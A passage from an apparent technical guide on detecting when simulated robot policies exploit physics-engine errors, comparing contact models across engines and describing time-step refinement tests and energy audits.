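Solving for all three laws at once is difficult, so the common engines relax at least one. The table gives the survey's classification, which includes DART (an older research engine) and RaiSim (an engine for legged robots).

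| Contact model | Engines | Signorini | Coulomb | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity problem | PhysX, Bullet, ODE, DART | Kept | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| Cone complementarity problem | MuJoCo, Drake | Relaxed | Kept | Kept |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Kept | Kept | Relaxed |
| Nonlinear complementarity problem | Some research solvers | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The linear model replaces Coulomb's friction cone with a pyramid, usually with four sides. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues analyze, a contact with $\mu = 0.5$ and 10 N of perpendicular force can resist 5 N along either axis of the pyramid, but 7.1 N along the diagonal. A policy could learn to push along the diagonal, where the grip is 41 percent stronger, and might keep that advantage in another engine with the same kind of pyramid.

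The cone model lets a sliding body receive a contact force without touching the surface. The gap is the product of the time step, the friction coefficient $\mu$, and the sliding speed. A foot that slides at 1 m/s with $\mu = 0.5$ and a 5 ms step would float 2.5 mm above the floor while the floor still pushed on it. Because MuJoCo and Drake both use this relaxation, a shuffling gait that benefits from the gap in one could also benefit in the other.

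To isolate these effects, Le Lidec and colleagues implemented the contact models in one program, with the same collision detection and equations of motion, and simulated a cube sliding across a plane. The cube veered off its straight path with the linear model and bounced with the cone model, which also gave it an energy considerably different from the exact solution. RaiSim's model came closer but removed too little energy, while the model with all three laws matched the exact solution closely. These were reimplementations, so the size of each error may differ in the engines themselves.

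Engines can also share a weakness in how they solve for forces. PhysX, Bullet, ODE and DART commonly correct one contact at a time and repeat the process. With a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 g cube, solvers of this kind failed to converge and produced unrealistic motion. The type of solver used in MuJoCo and Drake, which handles all contacts together, simulated the same stack successfully. Few robots encounter a mass ratio of a million, but accuracy improved as the masses became closer, so a heavy robot that steps on a light object could have a milder form of the problem. Moving the robot's policy from PhysX to Bullet might not reveal the problem.

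Comparing even a well-chosen pair of engines reveals little if the task doesn't involve the laws on which they differ. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with a controller that continually replans its motion. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed because its feet rarely slid. With 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under different contact models soon diverged. The controller wasn't learned, so the experiment doesn't show how often exploits occur. But it suggests that a pass on flat ground with good grip is weak evidence about a policy that will have to walk on slippery ground.

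### Three simulators and 550 real tosses

Simulators can make similar errors even when their contact models differ. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the cube's measured state and, for each simulator, searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses.

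| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error (% of cube width) | 13.5 | 25.1 | 14.9 |
| Average rotation error (degrees) | 16.5 | 21.7 | 16.5 |
| Best-fitting friction coefficient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

An average position error of 1.4 cm is fairly good for a tumbling cube. It is also close to the best these simulators could do by adjusting those three parameters, because the fit used the same tosses. Few engineers have 550 recordings of the object their robot will handle.

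Drake and Bullet had almost the same average errors, although Drake modeled a contact as a stiff, damped spring and Bullet modeled the bodies as rigid. Both made the cube bounce too little. Occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and it came to rest on a different face. An engineer who compared only Drake and Bullet could easily have mistaken their agreement for accuracy. Disagreement with them wasn't a sign of accuracy either, since MuJoCo produced more bounce, but with softer impacts and deeper penetration, and was the least accurate overall.

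All three simulators did poorly on several of the tosses. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly set these tosses apart, though they often involved an edge or corner hitting the table with friction. An engineer who lists the simulators' assumptions in advance will therefore miss some shared errors.

The study also used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues fed the recorded motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated motion with the real motion for 50 ms around each landing. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well, but when Cassie landed on the back of its feet, both made the robot twist more sharply than it really did. This is probably because both represented contact as forces at points. A single contact point in these simulations does not resist twisting the way a real foot does when it touches the ground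 over an area.

A policy trained in either simulator might learn to turn quickly by spinning on its heels. The turn would also work in the other simulator, but on the robot it would be slower or fail.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that simulators can be suitable for designing and checking controllers that involve impacts, and their results support this for motions like the ones they recorded. Training is a harder test of a simulator, because one that is accurate on average for ordinary tosses and jumps can still have large errors on a motion that exploits it.

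A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, which was not the best-fitting value in any of the three simulators. Entering the same coefficient in two engines therefore doesn't guarantee the same friction, which complicates cross-simulator evaluation. According to Isaac Lab's guide, PhysX, which combines friction across nearby contacts, can feel "grippier" than MuJoCo at the same coefficient, so engineers should expect to raise friction when they move a manipulation task from PhysX.

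That advice is sensible for getting a task to run, but it can make a check miss exploits. If the engineer raises the friction until the gripper holds the object again, this may restore the excess grip that the policy was exploiting. It is safer to adjust each engine to match a measurement of the real object before running the policy. A tilt test suits a slow grasp, and recorded impacts suit throwing or landing.

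### Engines that now share a solver

Software with different names can use the same contact solver. Isaac Lab 3.0, which NVIDIA announced in November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*), lets users switch between PhysX and Newton. According to Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends*, its default solver for Newton is MuJoCo Warp. *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)*, a documentation page from NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, describes this solver as an implementation of MuJoCo for NVIDIA hardware that the two companies maintain together.

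Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that Newton translates its model of the robot and scene into a MuJoCo model, then advances it with MuJoCo Warp. By default, it also uses MuJoCo's collision detection. With these settings, moving a policy from PhysX to Newton changes the contact model, while moving it from Newton to MuJoCo mostly keeps it. The same applies to a policy from MuJoCo Playground or mjlab, two other training toolkits that Google DeepMind lists as users of MuJoCo Warp.

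Isaac Lab's developers checked Newton partly by comparing it with PhysX. Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* reports that they transferred policies in both directions and ran a walking policy trained in Newton on a real G1 humanoid. The transfers are more informative than a comparison of Newton with MuJoCo would have been, because Newton and PhysX use different solvers. But the transfers can't reveal errors in a robot file that both engines read. The G1 run could reveal such errors, but only if they affect walking.

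Running a policy from MuJoCo Warp in the original MuJoCo is still somewhat useful, because the two are separate implementations and a coding error in one may not be in the other. MuJoCo Warp reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts, and its behavior is undefined if a scene needs more. PhysX on a GPU has a similar limit and can crash or drop contacts. A policy that piles up enough objects could conceivably benefit from lost contacts in both simulators. MuJoCo Warp records its overflows, and checking that record finds the problem more directly than switching engines.

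Conversely, one engine's name can cover several contact models. Newton also includes Kamino, a solver for hard contacts with friction, which Isaac Lab supports in beta on some tasks. Drake's contact solver changed between the two studies above. Acosta and colleagues tested a spring-based model, and Le Lidec and colleagues analyzed a newer one based on the cone model. A test report should therefore give the solver, its version and its collision settings along with the engine's name.

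### Two smart-home simulators that never disagreed

Few studies run two simulators on the same cases and then compare both with physical measurements. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so for AI agents that control household devices. Its simulators model devices such as lamps and switches but do not simulate physical contact, and the study involved no robot policies.

The team sent commands to a real smart light in a home and used a camera to check whether the light had changed by a set deadline, sometimes only 50 ms after the command. They first confirmed that the camera could reliably distinguish on from off. For 160 of these cases, they compared the stored physical results with the results from two simulators, SimuHome and S5-HES.

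SimuHome gave a pass in all 160 cases. S5-HES advances in 100 ms steps, so it could not determine whether the light had visibly changed in time in the 40 cases with a 50 ms deadline. It gave a pass in the other 120, so the simulators agreed whenever both could produce a result. But the camera showed that the light had not visibly changed in time in 30 of the 160 cases, including 21 of the 120 that both simulators had passed. The light eventually reached the correct state in all 160 cases.

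Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the share of wrong passes only from 18.75 to 17.5 percent. All of the improvement came from cases where S5-HES returned no result at the shortest deadline. S5-HES detected none of the failures that SimuHome missed.

These percentages do not apply to robots, because they depend on one home, its lights and the chosen deadlines, and no learning algorithm was searching for the simulators' errors. Physics engines also disagree far more often, as Lei and colleagues found with four robot simulators.

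In robotics too, simulators can agree and still share a mistake. The two lamp simulators had different code, but neither represented the short delay before a real lamp goes dark, and no number of matching verdicts could have revealed that. The failures were also visible only at short deadlines. Similarly, two physics engines might both show a robot finishing upright while misrepresenting how it landed.

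### Choosing an engine that differs where it matters

The choice of simulators should depend on how the policy earns its score. If it relies on sliding contacts, the two engines should relax different laws. PhysX enforces the Signorini condition, and MuJoCo enforces Coulomb's law and the maximum dissipation principle, so each law holds in at least one of them. This works only with MuJoCo's "elliptic" friction cone, because its other option is a pyramid, which PhysX always uses. MuJoCo and Drake are a poor pair for sliding because both allow a gap under a sliding foot. PhysX and Bullet are also a poor pair because both use the pyramid and correct one contact at a time. RaiSim pairs better with MuJoCo than with PhysX, since RaiSim and PhysX both relax the maximum dissipation principle.

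The second engine should model contact over an area if the policy pivots on a foot or twists an object between soft fingertips. Newton's own collision system offers "hydroelastic" contacts, which spread pressure over a contact surface. The engineer has to turn this system on because Newton's MuJoCo solver uses MuJoCo's collision detection by default.

That default also matters for hollow objects, because MuJoCo's collision detection works only with convex shapes. Newton's MuJoCo solver therefore replaces any other mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. A mug becomes solid, with no opening in its handle. Newton's own collision system can use the original shape. If the training engine also used a simplified shape, the engineer should correct it there before changing the engine.

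A different engine won't correct errors in the robot description. The engineer needs another source of information, such as measured masses for the robot's parts instead of the values in the file, or motor limits from test data.

An engineer can also test whether a candidate engine would catch the suspected kind of exploit by putting a deliberate error into a copy of the training simulator, such as feet that slide too easily in one direction, and training policies until they rely on it. The engineer then runs those policies in the candidate engine without the error. If 8 out of 20 still pass, the engine misses roughly 40 percent of exploits of that kind, and the 10 percent assumed in the example above would be too low. The deliberate error should resemble the suspected one, because an engine that catches bad friction may still miss bad collision shapes.

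When every available engine makes the same assumption, a small physical measurement can test it without putting the robot at risk. For example, if a policy depends on twisting a bottle cap with rubber fingertips, the engineer can press one fingertip against the cap with a known force, measure the torque at which it slips, and compare that with the slip torque in both simulators.

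## Repeating the run with finer time steps

An engine that takes smaller time steps follows its own equations more closely. If a policy's score depends on errors the engine makes within each step, the score should fall as the steps shrink. In the refinement test, the engineer runs the finished policy at its training time step, then at a half, a quarter and an eighth of that step, and checks whether the outcome settles and at what value. The test needs no second engine, so the robot file and joint order stay the same.

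### What to change and what to keep

The policy must keep acting at the same rate. Engines usually take several physics steps per action. Most robots in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) use four steps of 5 ms, and one uses ten steps of 2 ms. Both settings give one action every 20 ms. Starting from 5 ms, the test would use these settings:

| Time step | Physics steps per action | Actions per second |
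|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4 | 50 |
| 2.5 ms | 8 | 50 |
| 1.25 ms | 16 | 50 |
| 0.625 ms | 32 | 50 |

If the engineer halves the step but still takes four steps per action, the policy acts 100 times a second, and a sound policy may well fail. The same mistake can affect anything the code counts in steps instead of seconds, such as a motor delay, a filter on the actions or the length of an episode.

Each halving of the time step doubles the computation, so the four runs together take 15 times as much computation as the first. That is practical for a few hundred rollouts but rarely for training. *GS-Playground* (2026) notes that taking fewer physics steps per action usually makes simulation faster but may make it less faithful.

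The contact solver adds its own error. At each step it improves its estimate of the contact forces until the remaining error is below a tolerance or it reaches an iteration limit. *FACT* (2026), a project on simulated copies of jointed objects, set the time step, iteration limit and tolerance separately in MuJoCo, using 1 ms, 80 iterations and 10⁻⁹ for most objects. The engineer should tighten the tolerance in a separate run at the original time step. Smaller steps also make each contact problem easier to solve, so changing both at once would hide which error the policy relied on.

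More solver iterations don't always make a simulation more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues increased them in a test with a can in a basket, the can's median exit speed rose from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s.

Once the time steps are small enough, the error of a first-order method shrinks in proportion to the step. *Robust and Efficient Penetration-Free Elastodynamics without Barriers* (2025) demonstrated this for colliding elastic bodies. Suppose a robot walks 4.80, 4.40, 4.20 and 4.10 m in the four runs. Each change is half the previous one, so the distance is approaching 4.00 m. The training time step added 0.80 m, but most of the score is real. If the distances were 4.80, 1.90, 0.60 and 0.55 m, most of the score would have come from the training time step.

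Only a falling score suggests an exploit. A score that rises with smaller steps means that the errors were holding the policy back.

### Energy from the time step

A mass on a frictionless spring is the simplest case. It has position $x$, velocity $v$ and angular frequency $\omega$. Explicit Euler computes both new values from the old ones:

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$. After one step this becomes

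$$(v - h\omega^2x)^2 + \omega^2(x + hv)^2 = \big(1 + \omega^2h^2\big)\big(v^2 + \omega^2x^2\big)$$

because the two terms containing $xv$ cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$. One second contains $1/h$ steps, so the energy grows by a factor of about $e^{\omega^2h}$ per second. For $\omega = 10$ rad/s:

| Time step | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
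|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2.70 |
| 5 ms | 1.65 |
| 2.5 ms | 1.28 |
| 1 ms | 1.11 |

The correct value is 1. A policy that depends on this energy loses more of its advantage with each halving.

Semi-implicit Euler, which updates the position with the new velocity, keeps the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2x^2 - h\omega^2xv$ exactly constant. The last term is at most a fraction $\omega h/2$ of the energy, so the energy oscillates around a fixed level without growing over time. In the example, the energy stays within about 5 percent of that level with 10 ms steps and 0.5 percent with 1 ms steps.

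This holds only while $\omega h$ is below 2. For a 0.1 kg fingertip and a contact stiffness of 100,000 N/m, $\omega = 1{,}000$ rad/s, so a method that treated the contact as an ordinary spring would become unstable at steps of 2 ms. *Alloy* (2026), an engine that couples solvers for different materials, uses the same relation to decide how often its solvers exchange forces. It also performs a limited form of energy audit, rerunning a control period with finer steps when the work done between two solvers is out of proportion to the energy in the scene.

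Engines that use semi-implicit integration still need the refinement test, because they may calculate some forces from old values. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) describes a simulated vacuum gripper whose suction depends on its distance from a box. With 10 ms steps and suction forces calculated from old values, the box passed into the gripper.

### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

Open-loop replay repeats the recorded actions at the finer step. The robot receives identical commands, so any difference in its motion comes from the simulation. This works best for a short, suspicious event. For example, if a robot gains 1.5 m/s within 10 ms as its foot leaves the floor, the engineer can replay the rollout at the training step until 100 ms before the event, then switch to a quarter of that step. If the gain shrinks to 0.2 m/s, most of it came from the time step.

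The replay should start from the beginning of the rollout. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once bodies touch, and their restored runs drifted by millimeters to centimeters. They also found that changing the simulation from the first step altered outcomes that contact artifacts had not caused, which is a good reason to switch to finer time steps only just before the event.

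Replaying the recorded actions open-loop over a whole walk would make many sound policies fall, as it would in a second engine. Closed-loop replay lets the policy correct small differences, so it shows whether the policy can still earn its score. If the policy makes up the lost 1.5 m/s with ordinary effort and keeps its score, it didn't depend on the error. Because the policy may choose different actions in every run, the engineer has to compare average scores over many rollouts rather than compare rollouts one by one.

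### How engines behaved with large steps

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX by refining the time step. The motion of a robot in contact with objects has no exact solution to check against, so they ran each engine with a step of 1/64 ms and used the result as that engine's reference. They then simulated short pieces of the motion with steps of up to 32 ms and measured how far the bodies deviated from the reference. They kept the pieces short because, once two runs have separated, further differences may be physically correct.

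In another test, a simulated arm, modeled with 35 joints, gripped a capsule and swung it around. Fixed springs and dampers kept the hand closed. The table shows the largest time step at which each engine still held the capsule at the end. It omits Havok because no working joint controller was available for that engine.

| Engine | Largest step that kept the grasp |
|---|---|
| Bullet | 0.03 ms |
| ODE | 0.25 ms |
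| PhysX | 2 ms |
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |

All four engines held the capsule at small time steps. At larger steps, Erez and colleagues write, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model". The three researchers developed MuJoCo, and the engines have changed since 2015, so the table is a poor guide to choosing an engine today. But it shows that the same scene can have opposite outcomes at two step sizes that might both seem reasonable to engineers.

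In this test, large steps made the task harder, so they gave the policy nothing to exploit. Cheney's soft robots did benefit from large steps, because they moved by sinking into the floor between collision checks. Repeating their runs with finer steps would probably have exposed the exploit.

### Choosing steps by measured error

Halving every step wastes computation, because a robot may need very small steps only around impacts. CENIC adjusts the step as it goes. It computes the next state twice, once with a full step and once with two half steps, and uses the difference in positions as an estimate of the error $e$. If the estimate is within the accuracy $\varepsilon$ that the user requested, CENIC keeps the result of the two half steps. Otherwise it tries again with a smaller step. Before a safety factor of 0.9, the new step is

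$$h_{\text{new}} = h\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{e}\right)^{1/2}$$

With a 10 ms step, a requested accuracy of 0.001 and an estimated error of 0.004, the formula gives 5 ms, which the safety factor lowers to 4.5 ms.

Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC on a recording of a person remotely controlling a real robot. The robot dropped a spatula, spoon and mug into a thin-walled bin, then tipped them onto a wire dish rack. The simulated robot followed the recorded joint angles. A speed of 100 percent means the simulation ran in real time.

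| Setting | Speed | Obvious artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, 20 ms | 102% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21% | No |
| CENIC, accuracy 0.1 | 218% | Yes |
| CENIC, accuracy 0.01 | 463% | Yes |
| CENIC, accuracy 0.001 | 342% | No |
| CENIC, accuracy 0.0001 | 132% | No |

The artifacts included objects that rattled or passed through each other. CENIC removed the visible artifacts while running about 16 times as fast as the 1 ms simulation. The simulated objects still didn't move exactly like the real ones, which Kurtz and Castro attribute to chaotic motion and open-loop playback.

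CENIC solves three contact problems for every step it attempts. A second-order version needs only two, but it was 5 to 20 times slower when simulating a bin of hard objects because instability forced it to take tiny steps. All the CENIC tests ran on one processor thread, whereas training often uses thousands of parallel scenes. For now, CENIC seems better suited to checking finished policies than to training them, and Kurtz and Castro leave policy learning to future work.

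An engineer who uses CENIC for the refinement test should run the policy in CENIC at both a loose and a tight accuracy setting. Comparing a PhysX run with a CENIC run would be a cross-simulator evaluation, because the contact model changes too.

Contact forces need checking as well as positions. In a test with a peg wedged between two fingers, another error-controlled integrator produced noisy forces while the positions still looked right, and the gripper later dropped the peg.

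### Motions that diverge at any step size

In a chaotic motion, tiny differences grow exponentially until two runs look unrelated. If two runs start a distance $\delta_0$ apart, their separation after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Chaotic systems have a positive exponent.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for policies from three learning algorithms on seven simulated tasks. It was zero on every task when the robot took no action. On the four tasks with a walker or a running cheetah, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. In one walking example, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps, and the total reward also varied considerably.

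Finer steps help very little here. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* compared software releases that ran the same double-pendulum model. Their results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, but the difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, halving the initial error delays any given difference by only about ten steps.

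For a chaotic policy, the engineer should therefore compare success rates over many starting positions. Suppose a policy succeeds in 91 of 100 rollouts with 5 ms steps and in 88 of 100 with 2.5 ms steps. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be chance. A drop to 40 would be strong evidence that the policy depends on the step size. Repeating the original run with tiny changes to the starting position also shows how much the score varies when the step size stays the same.

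Averages can hide an exploit that occurs in only a few rollouts. Replaying the most suspicious rollouts open-loop over a short interval is a better test for such exploits.

### Settings whose meaning depends on the step

The refinement test assumes that the physical problem stays the same as the step shrinks, but some contact and damping settings change it. Erez and colleagues found that Bullet's damping setting for hinge joints roughly corresponded to the fraction of velocity that a joint keeps in each step. A joint that keeps 99 percent per step has 37 percent of its speed left after one second with 10 ms steps, but only 0.004 percent with 1 ms steps. A sound policy could easily fail in the finer run because its joints are so much more heavily damped. Erez and colleagues instead used their own joint controller in Bullet to keep the engine consistent with the others.

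MuJoCo sets contact softness with a time constant in seconds, but by default it raises any constant shorter than two time steps to two time steps. *FACT* used a constant of 2 ms with a 1 ms step, which is at the limit. With a 4 ms step, the same setting would give a constant of 8 ms. Refining the step from 4 ms to 1 ms would therefore also make the contacts much stiffer, even with the setting unchanged.

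Depenetration in PhysX can depend on the time step in another way. If the engine removes an overlap within one step, the exit speed is the overlap divided by the step length. When a foot sinks into the floor because it moves too far between collision checks, halving the step also halves the maximum overlap, so the maximum exit speed stays the same.

The can ejections that Zhou and colleagues studied had a different cause. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision code made it report a median overlap of 21.5 mm between a can and a basket where the two were not touching. Removing that overlap in one 4 ms step takes a speed of 5.4 m/s. If the false overlap stayed the same, a 2 ms step would double the speed to 10.8 m/s, making the ejection more violent without removing the false contact.

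Before shortening the time step, the engineer should look for settings that the engine applies per step and convert them so that their effect per second stays the same. Simple physical tests can reveal any that were missed. For example, a ball should bounce to about the same height at every step size, and a 1 kg block should sink equally far into the floor.

### Policies tuned to one step

A policy can depend on the time step used in training without gaining energy from it. In *PhySA*, coarser time steps worsened the retrained walking policy's joint acceleration even though the action rate stayed the same. The paper attributes this to brief spikes in contact force, which several short steps average out but one long step does not. A policy may therefore learn to react to velocities that occur only at the time step used in training.

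A run with a coarser step can help identify how the policy depends on step size. If the score rises with a coarser step and falls with finer ones, the policy probably benefits from integration error. If the score falls with both coarser and finer steps, the policy is more likely to be tuned to the training step. If each action normally spans four 5 ms steps, using three steps of 6.67 ms would keep the action rate unchanged.

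A score that appears at only one step size is unreliable, because a real robot has no time step. The policy may have been exploiting that step size or merely tuned to it. Retraining at a finer step helps show which, just as retraining without the error does for other simulator errors.

### Exploits that survive every refinement

Shrinking the time step brings a simulation closer to the exact solution of the equations and settings it uses. This reduces what Kurtz and Castro call numerical error, the remaining distance from that solution, but not what they call modeling error, the difference between the equations and the real world.

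A simulated gripper holds a 1 kg box between two fingers, each pressing with 6 N. With a simulated friction coefficient of 1.0, friction can support up to 12 N, more than the box's weight of 9.8 N. If the real coefficient is 0.5, friction can support only 6 N and the box falls. The simulated grip holds at 5 ms, at 0.6 ms and at any smaller step, because a smaller step makes the solution more accurate but doesn't correct the friction coefficient. A jump that needs 200 N·m from a motor that can deliver only 80 N·m also still works in simulation, since a smaller step doesn't add the missing torque limit.

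Errors in the engine's equations can also remain at finer time steps. In 2015, PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces, which affect rotating bodies. Erez and colleagues' reference runs for these engines omitted them too, so agreement with the reference could not reveal the error. Similarly, the gap under a sliding foot shrinks with the time step in a rigid contact model, but Kurtz and Castro report that in soft models like MuJoCo's it also depends on damping and does not vanish. A shuffling gait that benefits from the gap could therefore pass this test.

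Some overlap between solid bodies will also remain. Abuelsamen (2026) points out in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that its depth depends on the softness chosen for the contact. A robot that presses with 50 N on a contact of stiffness 10,000 N/m sinks in by 5 mm at every step size.

Two methods can converge to different results for the same problem as the time step shrinks. In *Enabling topography-resolving structural dynamic contact simulation* (2026), a study of vibrating structures in contact, an implicit and an explicit method converged to different motions, and the explicit method had more numerical damping.

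It therefore makes sense to refine the time steps in both engines before comparing a policy's performance across them. If its success rate settles at 95 percent in one engine and 40 percent in the other, the time step is unlikely to explain the difference, and the engineer can focus on the contact models and the remaining settings.

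## Checking where the energy comes from

A robot gains mechanical energy only when something does work on it, such as its motors, a person pushing it, or a rising floor. If a simulated robot gains more energy than these sources supplied, the simulator created the rest. An energy audit checks the log of an ordinary rollout for this surplus, so it doesn't require a second physics engine or smaller time steps. It can also detect errors that smaller time steps don't fix, such as a collision bug that launches the robot at every step size.

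### The ledger and its residual

The engineer chooses a system, usually the robot and anything it carries, and an interval of time. The system's mechanical energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^{T}Mv + \sum_i m_i g z_i + \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}k_j x_j^2$$

The first term is kinetic energy, with $M$ for the inertia and $v$ for the joint velocities. The second is the gravitational energy of bodies with mass $m_i$ at height $z_i$. The third is the elastic energy of springs with stiffness $k_j$ that are stretched or compressed by $x_j$. The energy residual over the interval is

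$$R = \Delta E - W_{\text{act}} - W_{\text{ext}} + L$$

where $W_{\text{act}}$ is the work done by the motors, $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the work done by anything else outside the system except gravity, and $L$ is the energy lost to friction, damping and impacts. In an exact simulation $R$ is zero. A positive residual means that energy appeared without a source, and a negative one means that energy vanished.

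Suppose a 12 kg robot starts at rest on the floor and ends at rest on a box, with its center of mass 0.5 m higher. Its gravitational energy has risen by 12 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 58.9 J. The motors did 40 J of work, the robot has no springs, and nothing else pushed it. Losses can't be negative, so at least 18.9 J is unexplained even without measuring them. If joint damping dissipated 5 J and the landing dissipated 8 J, the unexplained energy is 31.9 J.

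The 40 J has to be net work. If the motors put in 50 J and absorbed 10 J while braking, adding the two as positive numbers would give 60 J, which would seem to cover the whole climb.

Contact forces are part of the equations of motion, so if the engineer counts all their work as external work, the ledger balances even when depenetration throws the robot into the air. A floor that doesn't move cannot supply energy. Its contact forces can remove energy or return energy the contact stored earlier, and any further energy they add belongs in the residual.

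### Computing the terms from a log

MuJoCo can report kinetic and potential energy, but its *API Reference* lists the calculation as an optional feature that the user has to enable. ARIEL's *MuJoCo Data Class Variables Documentation* lists the actuator forces, actuator velocities and contact forces that the engine records, which supply most of the other terms in the energy balance. Pinocchio, a software library for robot dynamics, can compute both energies outside the simulator.

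A separate energy calculation has to include everything the simulator includes. With a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg m², for example, a joint turning at 20 rad/s holds 1 J in its rotor. Leaving that out for twelve joints at that speed would understate the kinetic energy by 12 J.

For motor work, the engineer multiplies each joint's torque by its speed and adds up the results:

$$W_{\text{act}} \approx \sum_t \sum_j h\,\tau_{j,t}\,\frac{v_{j,t}+v_{j,t+1}}{2}$$

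Here $h$ is the physics time step and $\tau$ is the torque the actuator model delivered, which may differ from the torque the policy commanded.

The sum has to run over physics steps because the torque can change several times between the policy's actions. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy acts every 10 ms, or once every five 2 ms MuJoCo steps. The table shows invented values for one joint during one action, with the average speed in each step.

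| Physics step | Torque (N·m) | Speed (rad/s) | Work (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.028 |
| 4 | −4 | 3.2 | −0.026 |
| 5 | −12 | 2.4 | −0.058 |

The joint received about 0.10 J. An engineer who logged only the first row and applied it to the whole 10 ms would get 0.40 J. At 100 actions per second, that mistake overstates motor work by about 30 J every second, enough to hide the surplus energy in the jump.

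Averaging the values at the start and end of each step also makes the energy check more accurate. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, by Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, includes a test on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. They added joint damping and random motor torques, then tried to recover the damping from the energy balance alone. With averaged power, they succeeded in 14 of 15 settings, with errors of at most 0.33 percent. With only the power at the start of each step, they got usable results in 2 of the 15 settings, and the damping was wrong by up to 96 percent.

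Logging every physics step is slow. Zhou and colleagues' monitor adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each 4 ms physics step in SAPIEN, a simulator that uses PhysX. That is acceptable for checking a finished policy but would slow training considerably.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A rollout with no exploit also leaves a small residual. In free flight, for instance, semi-implicit Euler makes a body of mass $m$ lose energy at a rate of $mg^2h/2$. For the 12 kg robot and a 5 ms step, this is 2.9 J per second, or about 1.2 J in a 0.4-second flight. The threshold has to be high enough that errors like this don't trigger it.

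To set the threshold, the engineer can simulate motions that already work on the real robot, such as squats, steps and small jumps, in the same engine with the same settings, and record the largest residual in any 0.1-second window of each rollout. If the threshold is the highest value among 99 such rollouts, another sound rollout of the same kind has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding it. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) similarly limits a policy's energy use to the highest consumption in 100 undisturbed episodes.

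Taking one value per rollout is important because windows from the same rollout resemble each other. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared fault-free simulations with each other, using tests designed to raise false alarms 1 percent of the time. When they treated several windows from each rollout as independent samples, the false alarm rate reached 10.2 percent. With one value per rollout, the highest rate was 1.4 percent, which is compatible with the intended 1 percent.

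A fixed percentage tolerance is simpler but can be too loose. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written physics simulations, allows a 5 percent error in its energy and momentum checks. If a robot's motors do 1,000 J of work in a rollout, a 5 percent tolerance is 50 J, which is more than the surplus in the jumping example.

The reference motions should be about as fast as the policy's, because numerical errors grow with speed. They should also last about as long. *Interactive Physically-Based Simulation of Roadheader Robot* (2022) found that a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method kept energy accurate over short runs but let it drift over long ones.

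Reference motions can contain the error the engineer wants to find. If every footstep in them gains 0.5 J from depenetration, the threshold will allow that gain. Simple tests with known answers help prevent this. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark of simulators against physical measurements, lets a pendulum swing and compares its energy at the highest points, where the energy depends only on height.

In *Dojo*, Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) used a more demanding test on a humanoid floating in space. They removed gravity, contact, springs, damping and joint limits, and gave the motors random commands for one second. A robot's own motors can't change its total momentum, so the momentum should have stayed at zero. They then simulated another 100 seconds, during which the energy should have stayed constant. MuJoCo drifted in every test, with time steps from 1 to 100 ms. Their own engine,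 also called Dojo, kept momentum constant to machine precision and showed no energy drift. The test measures an engine's error without contact, so a much larger residual in a walking rollout would suggest that contact is the cause.

### Fifteen planted faults

Energy is one of several quantities that can reveal a simulator error. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested a wider set of physical invariants, which are relations that must hold throughout a correct simulation. On Acrobot, total energy must stay constant when the motor is off. On Reacher, a simulated two-link arm, the fingertip's position must match the joint angles. The researchers planted 15 faults, one at a time, in their own versions of these simulations.

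| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | 7 | A link with mass 1.3 instead of 1.0 |
| Wrong equations of motion | 2 | A small constant torque that no motor supplies |
| Numerical method | 2 | Explicit Euler instead of fourth-order Runge–Kutta |
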